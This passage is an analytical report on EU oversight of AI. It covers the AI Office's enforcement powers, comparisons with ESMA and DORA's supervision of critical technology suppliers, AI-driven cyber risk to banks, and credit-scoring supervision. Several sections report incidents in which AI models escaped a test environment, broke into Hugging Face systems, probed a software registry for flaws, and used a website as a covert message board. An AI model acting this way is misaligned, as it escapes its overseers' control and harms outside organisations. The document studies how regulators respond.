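The fines on rating agencies fit this pattern. Under the Commission's original proposal, the Commission would have imposed the fines at ESMA's request. The final law let ESMA impose them but left it little choice about the amount, probably in part to avoid a challenge under *Meroni*. Keeping the amounts small was still a political decision. A newer EU law on companies that rate other firms' environmental and social records lets ESMA fine them up to 10% of annual turnover.

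Under these judgments, an independent AI agency could probably do much of the AI Office's work. Demanding documents, testing a model and checking whether a provider has published its training summary are well-defined tasks. Deciding how much systemic risk to accept in exchange for a useful model, or permanently keeping a model out of the EU, comes closer to making policy. An agency might still be able to suspend a model for three months if the model had broken into outside computer systems and its provider could not show that it had fixed the cause.

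The EU has used another solution for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for winding up a bank, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that such a plan becomes binding only once the Commission endorses it. An AI agency could likewise test models and propose orders for the Commission to adopt. This would satisfy *Meroni* but leave the final decision with politicians.

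### The plan to give ESMA more firms

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend ESMA's direct supervision beyond rating agencies. ESMA would supervise the most important trading venues, clearing houses (which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers) and securities depositories. It would also supervise all crypto-asset service providers, the companies whose licences caused the dispute over Malta. A new executive board with full-time independent members would take most supervisory decisions, much as AMLA's does.

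A year later the plan is not yet law, since it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states. GlobalCapital's *Don't be fooled by rhyming regulators* calls the expansion likely and mentions that members of the Parliament questioned ESMA's incoming chair, Carlo Comporti, about it. The European Central Bank supported the crypto part in November 2026, which suggests that this part was still undecided then.

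Luxembourg, Ireland and Malta, the most prominent opponents, argue that national supervisors know their firms better and that central supervision would add costs. They also have the most to lose. Luxembourg and Ireland host large fund industries and want them supervised locally, though the proposal leaves most supervision of fund managers at national level. Malta has attracted major crypto companies. The argument about local knowledge is reasonable for a firm with mostly local customers, but much weaker for a trading platform that serves the whole EU from one office. ESMA's experience with rating agencies supports central supervision only for firms like the trading platform.

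### Why the AI Office is part of the Commission

The Meroni doctrine makes it simpler to give broad powers to the Commission, which already has them under the treaties, than to an agency. The Commission also had experience of large cases against technology companies under competition law and the Digital Services Act, and it could act quickly. Novelli and colleagues note that it set up the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before the AI Act became law. AMLA, by contrast, will have needed about seven years from the Commission's proposal to begin direct supervision. A similar delay would have left the EU without a supervisor for several generations of AI models.

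An independent office was nevertheless a serious option while the Act was under negotiation. The two members who led the European Parliament's work on the Act proposed an office with its own legal personality, money and staff. DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* supported the idea on behalf of small technology companies. It called for experts from the member states to work in one place, issue binding decisions on technical standards, and train national authorities on advanced systems. It also called for the agency to help small companies find funding and to promote Europe's digital sovereignty. Such an agency would be independent of the Commission but still have to balance enforcement against helping the industry, as Poland's authority does.

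The best argument for independence from the Commission is that the Commission also promotes the use of AI in European industry and negotiates with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after opening its case. Later that month the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with that law, from entering the country. The commissioners who have to approve the next large fine on an American company will therefore know that it may damage relations with the United States.

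Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, already combines these roles. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she announced the AI Office's first requests to providers and is pursuing international AI rules through the G7, G20 and United Nations. There is no sign that combining them has softened the Office's treatment of any company. But if the Office closed a case shortly before a trade agreement, it would struggle to prove that the two were unrelated.

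An agency would face political pressure too. Member states usually sit on agency boards, where they may protect companies or one another, and Novelli and colleagues point out that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they work with. A separate agency also could not simply pay engineers more, because EU agencies largely follow the Commission's staff rules. Moving the Office in 2027 would distract a small staff during its first cases.

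The EU could get part of the benefit sooner by protecting the Office inside the Commission. For example, it could appoint the Office's head for a fixed term, publish the Office's technical findings before the commissioners decide, and require the commissioners to explain any departure from those findings. The legislators could then consider an agency when they next review the Act, with a few finished cases as evidence.

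### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over GPAI providers on 2 August 2026. A more detailed regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect eight days later. The regulation specifies, among other things, how providers must give the Office technical access to a model, how the Office selects outside experts, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may lead to a fine.

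The Office also opened three channels for reporting problems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, so a person harmed by a chatbot under its supervision does not have to go through a national authority. People who work with providers of systems or models can report violations confidentially. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can report that model's provider. None of these channels is clearly meant for an ordinary user who suspects a fault in the model itself, though a complaint about a chatbot may lead the Office to the underlying model.

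On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Until August, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative.

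Virkkunen told Henning (2026), in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Office had asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. As with AI systems, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send one that it must answer.

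Some of the best-known companies may not have received the August requests. Virkkunen said the Office had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact. Relying on informal contact saves a small office time, but voluntary answers are a weaker basis for enforcement. The Office seems to have reached the same conclusion about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had voluntarily supplied documents about incidents in which their models had gained access to other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

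By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk summarises. The Office has not publicly opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, and it has not ordered any provider to restrict a model, although Euronews describes these requests as an investigation.

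The Commission's public statements have been tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before such an order, the Commission normally offers the provider a structured dialogue, which can end in binding commitments. This is a sensible step, and a fine within four months would have been surprising, since the case against X took two years. But a request for information mostly yields a company's own account of itself. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, civil society groups and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

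### Whether OpenAI had to report its incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Brando Benifei, an MEP who co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

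Henning (2026), in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, confirms that OpenAI did report the incident to the Office. If the report arrived before the blog post, Benifei's complaint was accurate for the Parliament and the public but not for the Office. He still had a point, because the AI Act does not require the Office to tell either of them about such a report.

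Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, although the Office could not enforce it for the first year. The voluntary code of practice for GPAI, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a company's model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

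It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still being tested. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption. But one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, so its provider had reporting duties. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

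The second view seems more convincing for this incident. The exemption is a problem for models that are not yet on sale, because a company may discover a model's most dangerous abilities before release. The Act does not state that a test stops being mere development once the model reaches computers belonging to someone outside the test, although one could argue that it does stop there. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are already discussing whether to change the Act.

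It is also unclear what counts as serious. The Act's definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In September, independent researchers said that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Henning that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this incident. Henning concludes that the company may be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

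Accounts differ on another case, in which OpenAI agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Henning writes that OpenAI did not file one. The Office could prevent such confusion by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with confidential details removed.

Rating agencies have a simpler duty to tell ESMA promptly about any material change to the conditions under which it registered them. They don't first have to decide whether anyone has suffered serious harm. AI providers could have a similar duty to report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whether or not the model is on the market. The AI Office, rather than the company, would then decide how serious the incident was.

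### Staff, money and independence compared

| | ESMA and rating agencies | AI Office and GPAI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 300 for all of ESMA's tasks, of whom a small part work on rating agencies | More than 140 for all tasks, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Funding | Fees from the agencies | EU budget |
| Independence | Separate agency with a legal duty to act independently, but national supervisors hold the votes on its board | Part of the Commission, which takes the decisions on orders and fines |
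| Expertise | Specialists in ratings, with 15 years of supervisory experience | Mostly technical staff in the safety unit, a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 outside experts |
| Fining power | Basic amounts of up to €750,000 per breach, plus set increases, with a ceiling of 20% of annual turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Pisonero Hernández reported the AI Office's staff figures, which come from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* before the enforcement powers took effect. The figure of 40 is slightly higher than the 36 people Stan counted in July, perhaps because the two counts define the unit differently. Either way, the unit is about as large as the average ECB team for just one of the largest banks was in 2016, and it has to cover every provider of the most capable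 models.

Outside experts partly make up for this. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Cornelißen mentions that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But most panel members have other jobs and cannot follow one company from week to week as a permanent team could.

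The EU could give the Office more staff without creating an independent agency. The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission charge very large platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A fee based on profit would raise nothing from AI companies that make losses, so a fee based on turnover, like ESMA's, would work better. Suppose the Office wanted 100 more specialists at a cost of €150,000 each, and the providers it supervises most closely had a combined turnover of €100 billion. The fee would have to raise €15 million, or 0.015% of their turnover. Legislators would need to set the fee formula in law, because otherwise the Office might hesitate to upset the companies that pay for it.

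## Overseeing technology suppliers to the financial sector

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) oversee technology companies on which many banks, insurers and investment firms depend. DORA is the closest existing precedent for supervising a developer whose AI model many regulated firms use. In November 2025 the ESAs designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. The ESAs can question these suppliers and recommend changes, but they can't order a supplier to make them. Financial supervisors can only order the supplier's customers to stop using its services.

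### Why shared suppliers worry supervisors

Sharing a supplier can make each bank safer but the banking system more fragile. In a hypothetical example, 40 banks use 40 different suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that four or more banks suffer one in the same year is below one in a thousand. All 40 banks then switch to a single supplier with a 0.5% chance of failure. Each bank has halved its own risk, so a supervisor who looked at the banks one at a time would approve of every switch. But there is now a 1 in 200 chance each year that all 40 will suffer a serious failure on the same day.

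When regulators designated the 19 suppliers, their main worry was an outage at a technology company that many banks use, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Specialists call this kind of shared dependence concentration risk. A shared AI model could also cause trouble while working as intended, for example if it led many firms to sell the same bonds on the same morning. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) mentions this danger and reports that nearly nine in ten large euro area banks already use generative AI.

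Supplier failures are a common cause of technology incidents at financial firms. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, and about a third had effects across borders, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About 29% of the incidents (roughly 980) originated in failures at suppliers and about 10% (roughly 340) concerned cybersecurity, according to Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA*. An attack on a supplier could count in both groups. The direct effect on customers was generally limited, so most of these incidents were far from being financial crises.

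### From a register of contracts to a critical supplier

Every financial firm covered by DORA must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). The register shows who supplies each service and whether the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or its services to customers. For these functions, it also lists the main subcontractors. If a bank's payment software runs on Amazon's cloud, Amazon should appear in the register even though the bank pays only the software company.

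The ESAs used these registers to identify the suppliers that matter most, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. Together with national supervisors, they assessed how badly a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how far firms relied on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. DORA also requires them to consider the importance of the dependent firms, indirect dependence through subcontractors, and the supplier's whole corporate group. The ESAs then notified the suppliers they considered critical, who could object before the final decision. Only critical suppliers come under European oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. Financial firms alone have to manage the risk from all other suppliers.

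How easily a bank can replace an AI model depends on what it uses the model for. A bank that uses one to draft emails could switch to a competitor's in a day. A bank that has set its fraud alarms based on how a particular model scores payments may need months to test another. The registers can show that both banks use the same developer, but they show less clearly how hard it would be for each bank to switch.

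The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) may miss some uses of AI. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the financial system, points out that a firm can struggle to know where it uses AI, because models are in customer chats, internal tools and other companies' products. If a bank doesn't know that its document software relies on an outside model, the ESAs won't know either.

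Each critical supplier has one Lead Overseer, the European Supervisory Authority (ESA) responsible for whichever kind of firm holds the most assets among the supplier's financial customers. Banks are so much larger than other financial firms that the European Banking Authority (EBA) became Lead Overseer for all 19 critical suppliers, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The suppliers have had to pay fees for their oversight since 2026.

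### Questions, recommendations and pressure through customers

The EBA examines each supplier with a joint examination team of ESA staff and people from the national authorities whose firms use the supplier. These teams resemble the ECB's joint supervisory teams for large banks and may have the same difficulty finding specialists. They can inspect the supplier's premises and demand documents, including its own incident reports and information about its subcontractors.

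A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

After an examination, the EBA can recommend changes, for instance to how the supplier tests and releases updates or to its use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If it doesn't answer, or the EBA finds the explanation inadequate, the EBA publishes that fact. The daily penalty applies if the supplier fails to report on what it has done, but not only for rejecting a recommendation.

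If a cloud company refuses to keep backup copies of bank data in a second location, national supervisors tell the banks about the risk, and each bank must deal with it, for example by keeping its own backups. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to stop using the service until the problem is solved, or even to end the contract.

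The threat of ordering a bank to stop using a supplier puts real pressure on the supplier, because few suppliers want to lose their banking customers. But the order falls on the bank, which may have done nothing wrong and may need years to move its data elsewhere. Cloud companies know this, so the threat is more credible for a single service than for all of a bank's technology. National supervisors may also respond differently to the same refusal by a supplier. The EBA can try to align them, but only through non-binding opinions.

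Technology suppliers are harder to oversee when they are based outside the EU. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. DORA requires a designated supplier from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary within a year. If it doesn't, EU financial firms must stop using it. But the EBA can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the local authorities don't object. In January 2026, the ESAs signed an agreement with British regulators to cooperate on suppliers that matter in both markets.

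### The 19 suppliers and the missing AI developers

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) covers a wide range of companies, which can be grouped roughly by their main business:

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and running other firms' technology | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
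| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

The next supplier to fail may not be on the ESAs' list of 19 designated suppliers, however large those suppliers are. A-Team Insight noted that suppliers not on the list had caused disruptive incidents. In July 2024, before the ESAs had designated any suppliers, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which is also not on the list, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks.

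The first public results of oversight are modest. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) describes them in one paragraph. In 2026 the ESAs asked relevant critical suppliers how they were identifying and managing the new risks from advanced AI, and used the answers to set priorities for 2027. They have started to include AI in their examination method and expect to cover these threats in their 2027 examinations. This is evidence that large technology companies answer the ESAs' questions, but it is too early to know whether oversight has made any service more reliable.

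Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation under DORA in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework. No timetable exists, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been designated. But a supplier can apply for designation itself, and the ESAs must decide within six months. An AI company might apply because a common European examination could reassure cautious banks and spare it some of the banks' separate audits.

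For now, the EBA reaches AI models mainly through cloud companies. Microsoft sells banks access to OpenAI's models, Amazon sells access to Anthropic's, and Google sells access to its own. The EBA can therefore ask Microsoft how reliably it runs a model and how it installs new versions, but has much less access to information about how OpenAI trained and tested that model. Because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, OpenAI may not appear as a subcontractor in a bank's register. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI has no designated supplier for the model.

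### Three responses to AI-assisted attacks

In the summer of 2026, financial authorities responded to a different danger, that attackers would use advanced AI models against banks. The ESRB raised its rating of the risk of cyberattacks to the financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July it published a formal warning, *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

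The warning is mainly about time. Software makers often get about 90 days to fix a newly discovered flaw before it becomes public. Turning such a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or weeks, but the most capable AI models can do it in minutes or hours. Banks normally test a fix before installing it, because a bad fix can cause an outage. If AI reveals hundreds of serious flaws at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving some unfixed and testing its fixes less carefully. AI will help defenders too, but the ESRB expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term.

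The ESRB asked firms to review their defences thoroughly. It asked supervisors to include the new risks in their work, to make sure boards were committed to dealing with them, and to consider closer cooperation. It also promised to reassess the situation every quarter. None of this is binding, and the warning has no deadlines for firms or supervisors.

The ECB gave more specific instructions in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter of the same date to the heads of the largest banks. In it, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told them to submit an action plan by 31 October. In the short term, the banks are to fix flaws faster, improve their monitoring and check whether their suppliers are prepared. Over the longer term, they should replace outdated systems and get better at recovering from attacks. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions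 with the banks. It also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, which seems wise because the specialists doing this work would also have had to answer it.

Buch reminded the banks that they remain fully accountable for services they buy from others. This rule is reasonable when a bank is choosing a supplier, but a bank can't inspect the inner workings of an AI model or make its developer release updates more slowly. It can only ask the developer for these things, prepare a replacement or stop using the model.

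On 31 July the three ESAs followed with advice for the whole financial sector, including the many smaller firms that hadn't received the ECB's letter. They encouraged firms to get better at preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. One example in their annex is installing urgent fixes automatically, with a way to undo any that go wrong. The annex creates no new requirements, and a small insurer may do less than a large bank. Supervisors should check that a firm's board has clear responsibilities and invests enough in security. EIOPA (2026) described the statement as a basis for discussions between supervisors and firms. It may make those discussions more consistent across countries, but a weak firm could agree with the statement and change little.

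Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported in December that critics were urging the authorities to go further by developing "quick and dirty" answers and acting on large technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws. DORA gives the EBA a way to act on that record, because the EBA's recommendations to a critical supplier can cover how it releases fixes. Examining whichever of the 19 critical suppliers is slowest to release fixes would therefore be a good use of the 2027 plan.

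### Access to models and to the AI Office's information

The ESRB's warning also suggests that financial authorities did not have dependable access to the newest models. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access, because most leading developers are outside the EU and several had said that future models might be too powerful for unrestricted public use. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers find them. The ESRB feared that the single market in finance would fragment if only some banks or countries had such access.

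Supervisors have a similar problem because they are telling banks to prepare for attacks by models that the supervisors themselves may not have tried. ENISA's tests of such models help, but a bank supervisor also needs to know what the results mean for payment systems.

The AI Office should know more about these models than any financial supervisor, since it receives developers' incident reports and can test the models itself. The ESAs' statement mentions developers' duties under the AI Act as part of the "solid foundation" for dealing with the risk, but it describes no channel for the Office to share its evaluations or incident reports with the ESAs. The ESAs have a written agreement on critical suppliers with regulators in London, and one with the AI Office would make sense too. A similar agreement in 2019 probably helped the ECB get more information about money laundering.

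An agreement would have to deal with confidentiality. Developers may be less open with the AI Office if they expect every answer to reach dozens of authorities. The Office could instead send the EBA short warnings without technical details, for example that a certain model had become much better at breaking into banking software.

### One faulty update at 40 banks

Suppose that 40 banks in 12 countries use the same American model to screen payments for fraud. Ten buy access from the developer, 18 from a cloud company on the ESAs' list, and 12 from a firm that sells payment software. The developer is not on the list. One night it releases an update that makes the model flag ordinary payments as suspicious, and by morning the banks are blocking thousands of salary and rent payments.

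The banks would probably be the first to learn of the problem, from their customers. Each must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. National supervisors forward these notifications to the EBA, and those from the largest euro area banks also go to the ECB. The EBA and the ECB then work out which other countries' authorities need to know. By the next day the EBA might have all 40 notifications.

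The EBA might still not see that the banks' problems have one cause. Ten banks would blame the developer, 18 the cloud company and 12 the payment software, so the failure could look like three incidents. The registers would help the EBA connect them only if they listed the model behind each service. More detailed reports follow within days, but by then the banks may have worked out the common cause among themselves.

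If a general-purpose AI model failed and blocked payments at 40 banks for a day, the AI Office might learn of it from the news, even if each bank had reported a major incident. Even if the model posed systemic risk, the AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, and a day of blocked payments is probably reversible. The developer could therefore reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

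The authorities could then do the following:

| Authority | Whom it can question | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| National supervisors and the ECB | The banks, and suppliers through rights in the banks' contracts | Banks to improve their safeguards or, as a last resort, stop using a critical supplier's service |
| EBA, as Lead Overseer | The cloud company | No changes to the service, but it can recommend them to the cloud company |
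| AI Office | The developer | Changes to the model, through the Commission, if the developer has broken the AI Act or the model poses a serious systemic risk |

The contract rights let supervisors reach a company that the EBA has not designated. When a service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to allow audits by both the bank and its supervisor. The 10 banks that buy directly from the developer, and their supervisors, could therefore ask for test records. The other 30 banks would depend on what the cloud company or software firm had negotiated with the developer.

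The AI Act gives financial supervisors little extra help with fraud detection systems. They act as market surveillance authorities only for high-risk systems, and the Act specifically excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. They therefore can't use the 30-day procedure for getting information about a model from the AI Office. They can still contact the Office, but it has no deadline for replying.

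None of these powers would restore the payments that morning. The developer would presumably bring back the old version within hours, or the banks would switch to a simpler screening tool if they had kept one. Regulators could do more about the next update. They might want the developer to try new versions with a few customers first, announce releases in advance and keep the old version available for a month.

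The EBA could recommend such precautions to the cloud company, which would protect 18 of the 40 banks. It could make recommendations to the developer only after designating it. Those would help all 40 banks, although the developer could still refuse. The AI Office already has authority over the developer but would struggle to use it here, because a model that is too suspicious of rent payments doesn't necessarily breach the AI Act, and the Act's duties on systemic risk mainly concern dangers such as cyberattacks rather than ordinary reliability. This leaves the EBA responsible for reliable banking services without much power over the developer.

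Designation would narrow this gap more quickly than new legislation. It would also give the EBA a reason to ask the AI Office for technical help, because few bank supervisors can judge why an update changed a model's behaviour. The Office would learn how the model performs in thousands of real payment decisions, which laboratory tests can't fully show.

### Health and energy

DORA works because financial firms already had supervisors, the EU already had the three ESAs, and national authorities could give orders to a supplier's customers. Another sector would need an equivalent of each. It would also need a register of which firms use which suppliers, because authorities need that information to designate a supplier as critical.

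Energy is the more promising candidate. Large grid operators are few, they depend on one another across borders, and the EU has an agency, ACER, that coordinates national energy regulators. Major failures are also hard to ignore. When most of Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, in a blackout unrelated to AI, both governments had to respond within hours. ACER would still need new powers and technical staff to examine a software company. But if five grid operators used the same model to forecast demand, a regulator could find out with little more than the operators' registers of suppliers.

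Overseeing technology suppliers would be much harder in health care. The EU treaties leave member states to organise their own health services, and no European agency has a role over hospitals like the EBA's over banks. There are thousands of hospitals, and many buy AI as part of larger software packages. The authorities for medical devices can order a dangerous device off the market, but they would probably have no power to act if a model that drafts discharge letters failed at many hospitals at once.

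Suspending a tool as a last resort could also do more harm in a hospital than in a bank. A bank may lose money while its staff check payments by hand instead of using a fraud tool, whereas a hospital that loses a tool for finding strokes on brain scans may treat some patients later. An overseer would have to weigh the tool's mistakes against that delay, and would need doctors as well as engineers to do so.

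The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires many hospitals and energy companies to manage risks from their suppliers and to report significant incidents to national authorities. But it does not establish a European Lead Overseer, and reports about the same AI model could stay with separate national authorities.

If each sector copied the whole of DORA, a developer might have to explain the same update separately to the EBA, an energy overseer, a health overseer and the AI Office. It would be more efficient for the AI Office to test the updated model once and for each sector's authorities to judge what the results meant for payments, energy supply or patient care. The Office would then have to assess reliability as well as systemic risk, which would probably require a change in its mandate.

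A register of outside models is the cheapest first step and doesn't need a new European authority. Health ministries could ask hospitals which outside models support their most important services, and require software suppliers to answer when the hospitals don't know. If the ministries used the same name for each model, they could find out before a developer's next faulty update how many emergency departments depended on that developer.

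## A bank's credit-scoring system under two sets of supervisors

When a large euro area bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, a national authority checks whether the system complies with the AI Act. The ECB checks whether the bank's loss estimates, which may rely on the AI system's predictions, are sound. The AI Act lets the national authority share its findings with the ECB, but the ECB says it lacks a sufficient legal basis to share its own. In March 2026 it asked the legislators to change this, but they did not. Bank supervisors had a similar problem sharing information about money laundering, which the EU began to fix after the Latvian bank ABLV collapsed in 2018.

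### One set of predictions, two uses

Suppose a large Irish bank builds a machine learning system that predicts how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. The system uses income, debts, payment history and address, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%. According to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks were already using AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it.

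Annex III of the AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. The Central Bank of Ireland would oversee the bank's system as market surveillance authority. Because of the financial exception to the AI Office's powers, this would be true even if the bank had built the system on its own general-purpose model.

The bank also uses the predictions in its internal model, with which it calculates how much capital it needs. Such models start from the expected loss on each loan:

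expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

If a €10,000 loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would lose half the loan in a default, the expected loss is €100. The bank must also hold capital to cover losses beyond the expected ones, and the required amount depends on the same probability of default. If the predictions are too optimistic, the bank will hold too little capital, so the ECB has to approve the internal model and keeps checking it. Under Recital 58 of the AI Act, such capital models should not count as high-risk.

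The bank can't simply separate the two uses. EU banking law allows an internal model only if it also plays an essential role in approving loans. Without this rule, a bank could lend using realistic predictions and show its supervisor more favourable ones.

### Which duties banking rules already cover

The Irish bank is both the provider and the deployer of its system, so it has the duties of both under the AI Act. Banks already have to follow detailed rules on governance and risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 158* explains that the legislators wanted to avoid overlaps. Some AI Act duties therefore count as met if the bank complies with banking law.

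| AI Act duty | Does compliance with banking rules count? | Who mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Yes, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting | ECB, under banking law |
| Monitoring the system in use | Yes | ECB, under banking law |
| Keeping the system's logs | The bank keeps them with its other banking records | ECB, under banking law |
| Data quality, bias, accuracy and human oversight | No | Market surveillance authority |
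| Assessing the system before use and registering it | No | Market surveillance authority |
| Assessing its effect on fundamental rights | No | Market surveillance authority |
| Telling applicants that the bank uses the system | No | Market surveillance authority |

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, part of the Commission's online edition of the law, contains the rule on quality management, and its *Article 26* contains the rules on monitoring and logs. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system that may present a risk and to report serious incidents. The exception for banks mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so a bank presumably must still suspend such systems and report such incidents.

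If the bank breaks the banking rules by failing to monitor the scoring system properly, it can no longer claim to have met the AI Act's monitoring duty. The ECB is the supervisor most likely to notice, but it does not enforce the AI Act. The market surveillance authority that does enforce it may never hear of the problem.

### How the two supervisors could conflict

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each apply for a €10,000 loan, and 1,000 of the applicants live in a district where many families have a migrant background. The system correctly predicts that 6% of applicants from the district would default, compared with 2% of the others. The bank therefore refuses everyone from the district, although 940 of the 1,000 would have repaid.

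In March the ECB reviews the bank's internal model and is satisfied because its predictions are accurate. In September the Central Bank of Ireland investigates complaints and concludes that an applicant's address is a proxy for ethnic origin. EU law prohibits such indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it, so the Central Bank orders the bank to stop using addresses.

Without the address, the system gives every applicant the average risk of 2.4%, and the bank lends to all 10,000. If it loses half of each loan that defaults, its expected losses rise from €0.9 million on €90 million of loans to €1.2 million on €100 million, or from 1% to 1.2%. The bank could cover this with slightly higher interest rates. But the ECB may object that the model no longer separates safer borrowers from riskier ones. The bank also needs the ECB's permission to make a material change to an internal model.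 Getting permission can take months, and until then the bank can't obey both supervisors.

The bank could keep the address in its capital model and remove it only from lending decisions. It can defend some differences between the two, but the more they differ, the harder it is to show that the capital model plays an essential role in lending.

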